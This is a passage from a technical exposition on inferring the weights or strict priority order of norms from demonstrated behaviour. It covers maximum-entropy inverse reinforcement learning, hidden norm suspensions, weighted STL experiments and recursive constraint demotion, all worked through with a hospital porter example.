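Q(x, u) is the expected cost of taking combined action u in product state x and continuing from there. W is, as before, the total weight of the norms that the demonstrator suspends on that step. The equations differ from the planner's value iteration only in V, where a soft minimum replaces the minimum over actions. As β grows, the soft minimum approaches the ordinary one. The third equation turns the costs into probabilities for the next action. If the journey has a fixed end, the observer solves the equations backwards from the last step. If it is endless, the observer repeats them until the values converge, which Gleave and Toyer confirm will happen if γ is below 1.

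When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, this gives the same probabilities as the trajectory formula, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. Suppose the porter in layout 1 first decides whether to enter the private ward, and then chooses between the wet floor and the detour. The soft minimum of 3 and 2 is 1.69, and comparing this with the private ward's 6 gives a probability of 0.987 for staying out of the ward. A porter who stays out takes the detour with probability 0.731, so the overall probability of the detour is 0.987 × 0.731 = 0.721, as in the first table.

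With discounting, the two versions differ. The trajectory formula gives later violations less weight, so it predicts more careless choices late in a journey. In the action-by-action version, the demonstrator evaluates violations afresh at each step, without discounting those at the current step. Gleave and Toyer restore the link between the versions by raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γ^t, but the results are no longer true probabilities.

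The soft minimum also brings back the problem of duplicates. Ten actions that each cost 3 have a soft minimum of 3 − ln 10, or about 0.7, when β = 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a variant that partly avoids this. Their demonstrator makes noisy choices now but evaluates each action as if all later choices would be perfect, so V is an ordinary minimum. If the porter first decides to cross the wet floor and only then picks one of ten lines across it, the probability of crossing stays at about 0.26. That probability would still rise if the ten lines branched off at the first decision, so the result depends on how the observer divides the journey into decisions.

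Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia applied the causal likelihood to tasks in which a trajectory either succeeds or fails. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) had used plain maximum entropy for such tasks. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia object that Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation score gives no likelihood for Bayesian inference. Because the task is unknown, they cannot say in advance which parts of the history matter, and a model that keeps the whole history grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They therefore merge equivalent histories in a compact diagram that grows only linearly with that length.

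The problem is easier for an observer who already knows the norms, because the automata specify what to remember. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that the observer can then run the soft calculation directly on the product of the environment and the automaton.

### Suspensions that nobody sees

An observer sees the ordinary part of a combined action, such as opening a door, but not which norms the agent suspends. Each set of suspensions that fits the observed trajectory is one possible explanation of it. Even with a single norm and 20 time steps, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of suspension.

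One option is to use the reading that violates the norms least, which gives the violation values v(τ) in the soft formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz find this reading with the algorithm their planner uses to reconsider past steps. For an automaton with three internal states, the algorithm needs only three running totals.

The other option is to treat the suspensions as noisy choices too, and add up the probabilities of all the readings. The same algorithm can do this if it adds the exponentials instead of keeping the lowest cost. This is the usual way to handle unobserved choices in statistics, but here it has an odd consequence. Take a prohibition of weight w that fails at k of a trajectory's L steps. The porter must suspend it at those k steps and may also suspend it needlessly at any of the others. Without discounting, the exponentials for all the readings add up to

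exp(−βwk) × (1 + exp(−βw))^(L−k).

The first factor is the contribution of the minimum-violation reading. The second grows with every step on which the porter keeps the norm, because each such step allows another suspension that corresponds to nothing in the porter's behaviour. With β and w both equal to 1, ten more such steps multiply the total by about 23. Long routes therefore seem more probable simply because they are long, and this effect is largest for norms with low weights.

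Summing makes more sense when the readings describe different ways of repairing a breach. Two readings repair the breach when a walker shuts the gate one step late, but only one does when the gate stays open. Summing therefore counts shutting the gate late as slightly less bad than leaving it open, whereas using only the reading with the smallest violation makes them equally bad apart from discounting. The difference that summing adds is only about 0.69/β, however long the gate stays open.

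The minimum-violation reading has its own weakness, because it uses hindsight. If a walker opens the gate at step 3, whether the duty to shut it still counts as in force at step 4 depends on what the walker does at step 5. This is harmless when the observer only needs the total violation of a finished trajectory. But in an action-by-action likelihood, it lets later events affect the probability of an earlier action, which the causal version is meant to prevent.

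A mixed model avoids both problems by making the visible actions noisy and the suspensions exact. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator sees the next state before deciding whether to keep or suspend it. The demonstrator can then be modelled as choosing the option with the lower expected violation from there on. Apart from ties, this choice follows from the weights and the history so far, so the observer can work out the state of each automaton without looking ahead. The total violation may be higher than the lowest possible for the same behaviour, because this model cannot revise earlier suspensions.

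### Linearity in the weights

With the cheapest reading, the cost of a given trajectory is linear in the weights. The choice of which steps to skip seems to depend on the weights, but for a complete trajectory it does not. Each norm has its own automaton, and suspending one norm at a step has no effect on the others. The lowest total cost therefore splits into a separate problem for each norm:

min Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_{t∈Nᵢ} γ^t = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(τ), where vᵢ(τ) = min Σ_{t∈Nᵢ} γ^t.

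Here Nᵢ is the set of steps skipped for norm i. Multiplying every possible total for a norm by the same positive weight doesn't change which total is smallest, so the repair with the smallest total for the gate norm is the same whether its weight is 1 or 1,000.

The observer therefore needs to calculate v(τ) only once for each recorded trajectory. With certain outcomes, the logarithm of the likelihood is

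log p(τ | w) = −β w·v(τ) − log Z(w).

The first term is linear in the weights, so only Z is difficult to calculate, which makes the weights easier to fit. Summing over all the readings would lose this advantage, because the weights also appear in the factor for needless suspensions.

When outcomes are uncertain, a single trajectory's log-likelihood no longer splits into the same simple terms, because each action's probability depends on expected future costs. Gleave and Toyer show that the average log-likelihood over the demonstrator's whole distribution of trajectories still does. It is the sum of a term linear in the weights, a term for the soft value of the starting state, and a constant. For a finite set of demonstrations, this is an approximation that improves as the set grows and lucky and unlucky outcomes average out.

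For an unfinished trajectory, the observer also has to assume how the agent behaves after the last recorded step. If the observer assumes random behaviour, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do when inferring formulas, the expected later violations don't depend on the weights, and the total weighted violation stays linear in the weights. Their planner for conflicting norms instead adds the weighted violation expected if the agent keeps minimising it. The weights then affect what the agent is expected to do next, so they can also change which reading of the recorded steps gives the lowest total, and the observer has to work out the reading again for each new set of weights.

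## Fitting the weights

Once the norms are known and a violation cost has been chosen for each, only the weights remain to be inferred. Kasenberg and Scheutz first stated this task for norms in LTL in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), which is not described in detail here. An observer can also use general IRL methods, with violation costs in place of rewards. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes, there is an even simpler way to start.

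### Inequalities from choices

A perfect minimiser chooses an option whose weighted violation is no higher than that of any alternative. Each comparison with an alternative gives a linear inequality in the weights. An observer who knew γ and the scenarios that Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their vacuum-cleaning robot could therefore infer limits on the robot's weights from its behaviour. Let w₁ be the weight for cleaning, w₂ for damage, w₃ for injury and w₄ for interrupting.

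| What the robot does | What it rejects | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the puddle to dry | Vacuuming up the puddle | 2.9701w₁ ≤ w₂ |
| Warns the person and leaves the glass | Vacuuming up the glass | 0.792w₄ + 100w₁ ≤ w₂ |

The second inequality implies the first, so the puddle adds no information. Neither determines the scale of the weights, so the observer has to fix one weight first. With w₁ set to 1, the robot's weight for damage must be at least 100, but it could be a million. Even an observer who knew that w₂ was 200 could conclude only that w₄, which is actually 5, was at most about 126.

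To put an upper limit on w₂, the observer needs a case where the robot accepts damage. Longer-lasting puddles would not help, because with discounting the total penalty for a permanently dirty room is only 100w₁. A robot with w₂ = 200 would therefore leave even a puddle that never dried.

The robot does accept damage when it finds broken glass and cannot warn anyone. It is tempting to conclude that w₂ ≤ w₁ + 0.125w₃, since that was the cost of ignoring the glass in the original scenario. But this figure covers only the first time step. Leaving the glass there for good costs more, so the robot might still vacuum it up if w₂ were higher. The observer has to work out the cost of the whole rejected plan. If each entry into the room counts as one injury, a person who keeps moving between the rooms suffers about 6.5 injuries on average, after discounting. The choice therefore implies

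w₂ ≤ 100w₁ + 6.5w₃.

This limits the weight for damage only in relation to the weight for injury, which has no upper limit of its own.

### When choices contradict each other

The inequalities from the porter's twenty journeys contradict each other. One response is to look for weights that satisfy as many of them as possible. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) do this for people's choices between pairs of trajectories, looking for weights that score the preferred trajectory higher in as many pairs as possible.

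For the porter, any ratio w_W/w_D above 4/3 explains 16 of the 20 journeys, provided w_P is high enough. No weights explain more, and a ratio of 1,000 does as well as 1.4. This method ignores how strongly the porter favoured the detour in each layout. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) makes a similar criticism of current tools for learning STL formulas, which try to fit the data to a specification without learning preferences from how often people behave in each way.

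### Maximum likelihood

The likelihood does take frequencies into account. When outcomes are certain, the log-likelihood of one trajectory is −β w·v(τ) − log Z(w). Differentiating the first term with respect to wᵢ gives −βvᵢ(τ). Differentiating log Z gives

(1/Z) Σ_{τ′} −βvᵢ(τ′) exp(−β w·v(τ′)) = −βE_w[vᵢ],

where E_w[vᵢ] is the expected violation of norm i if the demonstrator has weights w. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the gradient:

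∂ log p(τ | w)/∂wᵢ = β(E_w[vᵢ] − vᵢ(τ)).

Increasing a norm's weight improves the fit when the model's expected violations of that norm exceed the demonstrator's, and decreasing it improves the fit when they fall short. At the best fit, the expected and observed violations are equal for every norm.

Differentiating again with respect to the same weight gives −β² times the variance of vᵢ. A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood never curves upwards. The same holds when several weights change together, so the function is concave. Any local maximum is therefore a global one, and an observer who keeps adjusting the weights to increase the log-likelihood cannot get stuck at a worse answer. But several sets of weights may tie for the maximum, or the function may keep rising without ever reaching one. Both problems occur in the porter's record.

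When outcomes are uncertain, only the average log-likelihood over the demonstrator's whole distribution of trajectories is concave. This average is linear in the weights except for the soft value of the starting state, which is subtracted. Gleave and Toyer show that the soft value is the maximum, over all policies, of expected reward plus an entropy bonus. For each policy this sum is linear in the weights, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The soft value is therefore convex, and subtracting it makes the average concave.

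In a short record, the exact log-likelihood also contains differences between the future costs the demonstrator expected and those that followed from what actually happened, and these differences can make the log-likelihood non-concave.

Matching the observed violations can also make bad luck look like carelessness. Suppose the porter takes the corridor that has a 50% chance each day of having ten wet steps. Over five days the expected number of wet steps is 25, but if the corridor is wet on four of those days, the porter takes 40. An observer who matches the 40 will set w_W too low. For a single decision like this, the exact likelihood uses the violations expected from the chosen action, which total 25 over the five days.

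### The fitting loop

The gradient leads to a simple procedure, which Gleave and Toyer set out for rewards:

1. Start with a guess for the weights.
2. Plan with those weights, using soft value iteration.
3. Follow the resulting policy forward from the starting state to find the expected violation of each norm.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the expected violation minus the observed violation, keeping all the weights positive.
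5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The porter's building needs no planning. If all three weights start at 1 and β is 1, the first comparison gives these totals for the twenty journeys:

| | Private-ward steps | Wet steps | Overdue steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with all weights at 1 | 21.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Observed | 0 | 12 | 46 |
| Expected minus observed | 21.8 | 0.0 | −34.0 |

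Adding one-hundredth of each difference to the weights gives w_P = 1.22, w_W = 1.00 and w_D = 0.66. The weight on wet floors will still change later, once the other two have changed.

In larger problems, step 2 takes almost all the computing time. With γ at 0.99, each round of value iteration is guaranteed to reduce the remaining error by only 1 per cent, so reducing it a hundredfold can take about 460 rounds. A hundred weight updates could then take 46,000 rounds, each covering the whole product model. Starting each plan from the previous one's values helps, because the weights change little between updates.

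Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, also say that repeated planning takes up much of the computation in standard IRL methods. They treat the search for costs and a policy as one optimisation problem and update both together in small steps. Their method needs only samples of the environment's transitions and of the demonstrator's behaviour.

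### The porter's weights

In layout 1, the porter took seven detours and three wet journeys. With β = 1, the soft formula makes the ratio of their probabilities exp(3w_W − 4w_D), so the best fit satisfies

3w_W − 4w_D = ln(7/3) = 0.847.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. For example, w_W is 0.42 if w_D is 0.1, and 13.6 if w_D is 10. Both pairs fit the record from layout 1 equally well, and the ratio w_W/w_D could be any number above 4/3.

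Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, state that avoiding this problem in general requires the differences between the options to span every dimension, so that every change in the weights affects at least one comparison. In layout 1, the only comparison between the wet floor and delay is three wet steps against four overdue steps, and raising w_W by 4 and w_D by 3 leaves it unchanged.

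Layout 2 adds a different comparison. The porter took nine detours and one wet journey there, so

3w_W − 2w_D = ln 9 = 2.197.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2w_D = 1.350. The estimates are therefore w_D = 0.675 and w_W = 1.182, which makes one wet step as bad as about 1.75 overdue steps.

These weights exactly reproduce the porter's frequencies in both layouts. This does not show that the model is right, because there are two adjustable weights and only two frequencies to match. Testing the model requires a third layout.

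The estimates are also imprecise. The usual large-sample approximation, which is rough for only twenty journeys, gives standard errors of 0.63 for w_D and 0.74 for w_W. If one more of the ten journeys in layout 2 had crossed the wet floor, the estimates would have fallen to 0.27 and 0.64. The record is only 1.9 times as probable under the best weights as it would be if the porter did not care about delay.

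Cherukuri and Lala show how the number of comparisons needed depends on the desired accuracy. To estimate d weights to within an error ε, with probability 1 − δ, the number of noisy comparisons has to grow in proportion to

d log(1/δ)/ε².

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The result does not give the number of comparisons needed for the porter, because it leaves out a constant that depends on the options and the noise. It also assumes that one fixed set of weights governs all the comparisons.

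### A norm that the porter never broke

The porter never entered the private ward, but the model gives that route some probability at any finite w_P. The expected number of private steps is therefore above the observed number, zero, so the likelihood keeps rising as w_P increases and no finite value maximises it.

The record does contain evidence against low values. With the other two weights at their estimates, the likelihood compares with its limit for very large w_P as follows:

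| w_P | Likelihood relative to the limit |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.95 |

A value of 1.5 is implausible because the porter would then probably have used the private ward at least once in twenty journeys. Values above 4 all fit the record about equally well.

A prior, which is a probability distribution that expresses what the observer considers plausible before seeing the journeys, makes the estimate finite. A simple choice is an exponential prior with mean m, whose density is (1/m) exp(−w_P/m). The logarithm of this density has slope −1/m in w_P, so the prior adds −1/m to the gradient. The total gradient is zero when the expected number of private steps in the twenty journeys equals 1/m.

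| Prior mean | Estimate of w_P |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.96 |

For the same journeys, each doubling of the prior mean adds about 0.35 to the estimate, so the observer should report the prior along with the estimate.

The prior also has to suit the units. Grover and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to stay 2 metres from a wall and keep the temperature above 18 degrees. If the distance is in millimetres, a shortfall of 20 could mean the robot is 2 centimetres too close to the wall or the room is 20 degrees too cold. Fitted weights can compensate for a change of units, but a prior that favours small weights will then favour different behaviour unless the observer rescales the prior too.

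Junca and Leiva use prior beliefs in a similar way. Their observer starts with a guess at the demonstrator's costs, then looks for costs close to that guess and a policy that is optimal under them. The policy must do at least as well as the demonstrator under those costs, so the demonstrator need not be perfect. For norms, the guess could be a designer's initial weights.

### A range of weights instead of one

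Bayesian fitting keeps every set of weights in play, with a probability for each. This posterior distribution is proportional to the likelihood multiplied by the prior:

p(w | record) ∝ p(record | w) p(w).

With a prior mean of 2 and the other two weights again held at their estimates, the posterior median of w_P is 4.0. The central 95 per cent interval runs from just above 2 to about 10. Doubling the prior mean moves the upper end to about 17 but leaves the lower end close to 2. The lower end depends mainly on the journeys and the upper end mainly on the prior.

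A posterior also shows which combinations of weights the record supports. The estimates of w_W and w_D have a correlation of about 0.97, so if one is too high, the other almost certainly is too. The observer can therefore be more confident about some comparisons than about either weight alone. The same large-sample approximation gives a probability of about 0.89 that the porter prefers the detour in layout 1.

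Calculating a posterior takes much longer than finding the best weights. For three norms, the observer could try 50 values of each weight, which gives 125,000 combinations. For ten norms, the same grid would have almost 10¹⁷. Observers therefore usually draw samples. A common method starts from one set of weights, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects it based on how it affects the posterior probability. Each proposal requires a new plan, so if a plan takes one second, 10,000 proposals take almost three hours.

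Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments. The calculation is easier with very few unknowns. *SocialTraj* (2025), a system for predicting traffic, infers a single angle for each driver that describes how they balance their own interests against those of others. It updates a posterior over this angle as new trajectories arrive.

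### Experiments with weighted signal temporal logic

Much of the recent work on fitting weights for known rules uses weighted STL, in which weights multiply the robustness of each part of a formula. For "A and B", the score is the smaller of w_A × η_A and w_B × η_B. If a trajectory breaks at least one rule, minimising its violation therefore means minimising the largest weighted violation rather than the sum. This could explain why the porter preferred six wet steps and six overdue steps to ten of either.

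An observer can't simply read the weights as a list of priorities, because a weight's effect also depends on whether the trajectory satisfies the rules. A larger weight gives a rule more influence on the score when the trajectory breaks both A and B, but less when it satisfies both, because the rule is then less likely to provide the smaller value.

The 2023 study by Karagulle and colleagues tested this approach with eight people. Each compared fifty pairs of simulated drives up to a stop sign and fifty pairs approaching a pedestrian crossing. The researchers tried 1,000 random sets of weights, kept the set that best fit 35 of the fifty pairs, and tested it on the other 15. They repeated this with ten different splits of the data.

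| Method | Stop sign, test accuracy | Pedestrian crossing, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient search | 72.4% | Too slow to finish |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The Bradley–Terry model gives each of two options a probability of being chosen, and a support vector machine is a general-purpose classifier. Weighted STL predicted choices slightly better than either, but the differences are small for a sample of eight people. The participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and every method did worse at predicting the choices of those who were less consistent.

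The methods differed more in safety. Positive weights cannot change the sign of a score, so weighted STL always ranks a lawful drive above an unlawful one. For one participant, the researchers tested the methods on pairs of one lawful and one unlawful drive. After training only on lawful drives, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the lawful drive higher in 40 per cent of pairs and the support vector machine did so in 31 per cent. Adding unlawful drives to the training data raised these figures to 87 and 100 per cent.

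This guarantee is useful for designing a car but limits what can be inferred about someone's actual priorities. No weights can represent a driver who prefers rolling slowly past a stop sign to stopping, as the researchers say some drivers do. The guarantee also doesn't help to choose between options in a norm conflict, because every option breaks at least one rule. Participants compared only lawful drives, so the study did not test how people rank violations.

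Random search can miss the best weights, so in 2025 Karagulle and colleagues turned the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Nested formulas multiply unknown weights together, and products of unknowns are not linear. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. Because logarithms need positive numbers, the method first removes the parts of the formula that cannot affect the score, and it compares absolute values when the score is negative.

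When the data are demonstrations, the method searches within set limits for weights that give the demonstrated trajectories high total scores. If the demonstrations satisfy the formula, raising a weight never lowers their scores, so without a further penalty on large weights, setting every weight to its upper limit is always one of the best solutions, whatever else the demonstrator did. The likelihood avoids this problem because Z also depends on the rejected trajectories.

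Neither of the paper's experiments fitted weights to demonstrations in this way. In the first, a robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding an unsafe area. The researchers made five pairs of trajectories and invented three sets of preferences over them. Reversing a single preference changed the route that the fitted weights produced.

The second experiment used finishing orders from the Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula had five parts, covering laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The researchers fitted its weights to the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races, then tested them on the 2025 race. The solver started from the best of 10,000 random sets of weights and had four hours to improve on it.

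| Cars included | Method | Pairs in the right order, training | Pairs in the right order, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Random search | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Finishers only | Linear program | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars | Random search | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| All cars | Linear program | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The linear program fitted the training races better in both cases, but for finishers alone the improvement did not carry over to the test race. When the researchers removed lap times from the formula and included all cars, training accuracy rose to 90.2 per cent but test accuracy fell to 64.7 per cent, because the formula had fitted chance features of the training races.

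The order of importance also depended on the set of cars. Starting position was most important when the analysis included only cars that finished, and lap times were most important when it included all cars. Nobody chooses the finishing order, so these weights show which factors are associated with a good result, not anyone's priorities.

No search can succeed if no weights produce the observed ranking. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, using the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four trajectories with (x, y) values of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Changing the weights produces only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. Writing the formula twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 possible without changing its logical meaning, but joining the copies with "and" does not help.

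They also developed a test that can confirm that a formula allows every ranking of a given set of trajectories. In the robot's navigation task, the test could not confirm this for a set of 12 similar trajectories, but that does not prove that some ranking is impossible. The same formula could produce every ranking of at least one set of 45 trajectories, though the robot might not be able to follow all of them.

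## Fitting a strict order

In a strict order, no amount of lower-ranked violation outweighs any higher-ranked violation. The observer fits such an order by working out which rankings each choice rules out. An observer who fits weights can change them slightly and see whether the fit improves, but a strict order has no gradient to follow, because swapping two norms either changes the predicted choice or has no effect.

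### What one choice implies

Suppose the demonstrator took option x when option y was available. Under a strict order, the highest-ranked norm on which the two options differ decides between them. If the demonstrator made no mistake, x must violate that norm less than y does. This gives the comparison rule:

*Some norm that x violates less than y does must outrank every norm that x violates more than y does.*

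The inferred order depends only on which plan violates each norm more, not on the size of the difference. A porter who accepts eight overdue steps to avoid three wet ones ranks the norm against wet steps (W) above the norm against overdue steps (D), and so does a porter who accepts only one overdue step to avoid them. If the chosen plan x violates some norm more than the rejected plan y does, and violates no norm less, no strict order can explain the choice.

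When several norms favour x, the rule does not determine which of them ranks high enough. For example, a porter might accept a delay to avoid a wet route through the private ward. P or W must then outrank D, but the choice does not show which.

In the porter's building, each route breaks only one norm, so every comparison ranks one particular norm above another. Each journey gives two comparisons, one with each rejected route.

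| Route taken | Journeys | Compared with the private ward | Compared with the other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 16 | P outranks D | W outranks D |
| Wet | 4 | P outranks W | D outranks W |

### Building the order from the top

If the comparisons are consistent, a simple greedy procedure finds an order that fits them all:

1. For each comparison, list the norms that count in favour of the chosen option and those that count against it.
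2. Put at the top every norm that never counts against a chosen option.
3. Drop every comparison in which one of these norms counts in favour of the chosen option, because the ranking now settles it.
4. Repeat with the remaining norms and comparisons, and place the results one level lower. If every remaining norm counts against some chosen option, stop, because no strict order fits.

With only the sixteen detours as data, D counts against the chosen route every time, while P and W never do. P and W therefore share the top rank, which settles all the comparisons, and D ranks below them.

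Linguists know this procedure as recursive constraint demotion. Bruce Tesar and Paul Smolensky developed it for Optimality Theory, in which all languages share the same constraints on pronunciation but rank them differently. Speakers use whichever form violates the ranked constraints least. Tesar (1995) points out in *Computational Optimality Theory* that a child who hears one correct form also learns that every alternative form is worse. Similarly, each of the porter's journeys is evidence about every route the porter rejected.

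Tesar's worked example uses a word with the pattern vowel, consonant, vowel, consonant. The learner hears a version with a consonant added at the start and the final one dropped, and compares it with three alternatives.

| Pronunciation | Constraints violated |
|---|---|
| Heard: add a first consonant, drop the last one | Don't drop sounds; don't add consonants |
| Change nothing | Start syllables with a consonant; don't end them with one |
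| Drop the first vowel and the last consonant | Don't drop sounds (twice) |
| Drop the first vowel, add a vowel at the end | Don't drop sounds; don't add vowels |

The form the learner heard violates only "don't drop sounds" and "don't add consonants", so the other three constraints go to the top. That settles the comparisons with the unchanged word and with the version that adds a vowel. The remaining alternative drops two sounds, while the heard form drops one and adds a consonant. "Don't drop sounds" therefore comes next and "don't add consonants" last, and the learner has worked out from one word how this simple language forms its syllables.

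The procedure places each norm as high as the data allow, which may be higher than the data require. In Tesar's example, "don't add vowels" ends up above "don't drop sounds", although no comparison requires this. A norm can also reach the top because the demonstrator never had a reason to break it. To test whether the data require norm A to outrank norm B, the observer can add an artificial comparison that requires B to outrank A and run the procedure again. If the procedure then fails, A outranks B in every order that fits the original data.

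### Why the procedure works

Eisner (2000) proves in *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory* that the procedure succeeds if a consistent order exists. The norm at the top of such an order can never count against a chosen option, because no higher norm could outweigh it, so step 2 always finds at least one norm.

Moving the step 2 norms to the top of the consistent order keeps it consistent, because they settle comparisons only in favour of the chosen options, and the remaining norms settle the other comparisons as before. The smaller problem therefore has a consistent order too, and the same argument applies until no norms are left.

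Eisner also shows how to organise the calculation so that its running time is proportional to the number of norms times the number of comparisons. With 12 norms and 1,000 comparisons, this takes a table of about 12,000 entries, which is far less work than testing every possible order.

There are often too many alternative trajectories to list, so Eisner's solution uses a planner to build the ranking one norm at a time. The observer adds a norm only if every demonstrated trajectory is still among the best under the norms ranked so far plus the new one. With 12 norms, this takes at most 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 planning runs per demonstration, or about half a minute at the 0.38 seconds per plan that Halder and colleagues measured.

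The test relies on the planner finding the best trajectory. If the planner misses a better alternative, the observer may accept a norm that should have ranked lower. Eisner proves that checking whether one form is the best under a known ranking can be very hard in the worst case, so the method reduces the number of plans needed but not the difficulty of computing each one.

When violations are measured on a continuous scale, two plans rarely tie on the top norm, so that norm may decide every comparison and leave no evidence about how the others rank. Sorting violations into bands also helps with this problem.

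### When no order fits

With all twenty of the porter's journeys, the procedure ranks P highest, which settles every comparison with the private ward. It then stops because sixteen comparisons require W to outrank D and four require the reverse, so W and D each count against some route the porter chose. No strict order fits the whole record, but the observer now knows that the conflict is between W and D.

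The observer can then look for the order with the fewest contradictions. The porter's three norms have only six possible orders, so the observer can check them all.

| Order, highest first | Predicted route | Journeys contradicted (of 20) | Comparisons contradicted (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, W, D | Detour | 4 | 4 |
| W, P, D | Detour | 4 | 8 |
| P, D, W | Wet | 16 | 16 |
| D, P, W | Wet | 16 | 32 |
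| W, D, P | Private | 20 | 24 |
| D, W, P | Private | 20 | 36 |

The best order is P, W, D. Counting journeys alone cannot separate it from W, P, D, because the lowest-ranked norm determines the predicted route and both orders rank D lowest. Counting comparisons does separate them, because ranking W above P makes the wet floor the worst of the three routes, yet the porter chose it on all four journeys that were not detours.

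Finding the best order can be very hard for larger sets of norms. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, studied a similar problem from psychology, where people judge which of two cities is larger by checking a list of yes-or-no cues in a fixed order. They proved that finding the cue order with the fewest errors is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

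The proof starts from a known hard problem, which can be pictured as placing as few guards as possible at the corridor junctions of a hospital so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. The corresponding ranking problem has a norm for each junction and one extra norm, Z. For each junction, a comparison requires Z to outrank that junction's norm. For each corridor, a comparison requires the norm of at least one of its two junctions to outrank Z.

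Ranking a junction's norm above Z then corresponds to placing a guard there, and it contradicts one comparison. Leaving a corridor unguarded also contradicts one comparison, so it is no better than adding a guard. The minimum number of contradictions therefore equals the minimum number of guards needed, and any fast method for finding the best order would also solve the guard problem quickly.

Even an approximate answer is hard to find. Schmitt and Martignon prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to stay within any fixed multiple of the minimum number of errors. Getting enough data is a much smaller problem. They show that the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of cues, even though the number of possible orders grows far faster.

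### Practical methods

The greedy procedure needs only a small change to handle contradictions. At each step, the observer picks the norm that counts against the fewest chosen options, then drops every comparison on which that norm distinguishes the options. For the porter, P counts against the chosen route in none of the 40 comparisons, W in 8 and D in 32. After the observer ranks P first, 20 comparisons remain. W counts against the chosen route in 4 of these and D in 16, so the resulting order is P, W, D.

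Schmitt and Martignon prove that this greedy method finds a perfect order if one exists. Otherwise, with n cues, it makes at most n times as many errors as the best order. The proof depends only on which option each cue favours, so it also applies to norms whose violations are counted. But in one of their examples with six cues, the greedy method gets all six comparisons wrong, while the best order gets two wrong.

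Ranking each norm by how often it favours the chosen option when it distinguishes the two can miss an order that makes no errors. This corresponds to how "take-the-best", a well-known model of human judgement, ranks its cues. In another of Schmitt and Martignon's examples, the second cue is right in two of four comparisons and the third in two of three, so this method puts the third above the second. But the second cue is wrong only where the first cue already decides the comparison, and the order first, second, third makes no errors.

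With few norms, the observer can find the exact answer. Eight norms have 40,320 orders, which a computer can check quickly given a table of the violations. For larger sets, the observer can find the best order of each subset of norms from the best orders of smaller subsets, because the number of comparisons a norm gets wrong depends on which norms rank above it but not on their order. Twelve norms have only 4,096 subsets, and twenty have about a million.

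### Adding an error rate

Counting contradictions gives a best order but no measure of how much better it is. For that, the observer needs a probability of error. Suppose that the porter follows the order with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes the one other route in use. If an order contradicts k of N journeys, its log-likelihood is

(N − k) ln(1 − ε) + k ln ε.

With ε = 0.2, the log-likelihood is 16 ln 0.8 + 4 ln 0.2 = −10.01 for the order P, W, D and −26.64 for P, D, W. The record is therefore about 17 million times less probable under P, D, W than under P, W, D. The best-fitting ε for P, W, D is 0.2 because that is the share of journeys that contradict this order.

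For any fixed error rate below one half, the order that contradicts the fewest journeys has the highest likelihood. The limit is necessary. With ε = 0.8, the order P, D, W would also score −10.01, because the porter would usually do the opposite of what the order requires.

Allowing errors only on the one other route in use leaves out the private ward, and the observer knows which routes are in use only from the record. If an error is equally likely to lead to either of the other two routes, the log-likelihood of P, W, D falls to −12.78. The order W, P, D has the same log-likelihood, so the record does not help to rank P and W.

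A more detailed error model can separate the orders P, W, D and W, P, D. Suppose the porter considers the routes from best to worst and passes over each of the first two by mistake with probability 0.2. The porter then takes the best, second-best and worst routes with probabilities 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04. P, W, D scores −10.90 and W, P, D scores −16.45, so the record is 256 times as probable under the first order. The evidence that P outranks W therefore depends on the assumption that worse mistakes are rarer.

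When there are too many orders to check, the observer can sample them the same way as weights, proposing a random swap of two norms at each step. Under the first error model, if all orders are equally plausible beforehand, the method accepts every swap that does not increase the number of contradicted journeys. If ε = 0.2, it accepts other swaps with probability 1/4 for one extra contradicted journey, 1/16 for two, and so on. After many steps, the share of sampled orders with W above D estimates the probability that W outranks D. The observer can then report which parts of the ranking are uncertain.

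Linguists have also dealt with noise by putting constraints on a continuous scale. Eisner cites Boersma's Gradual Learning Algorithm and Johnson's maximum-likelihood method as examples. Both can handle errors and free variation, but Eisner notes that it is hard to judge how long they take without running them.

### Learning from stated comparisons

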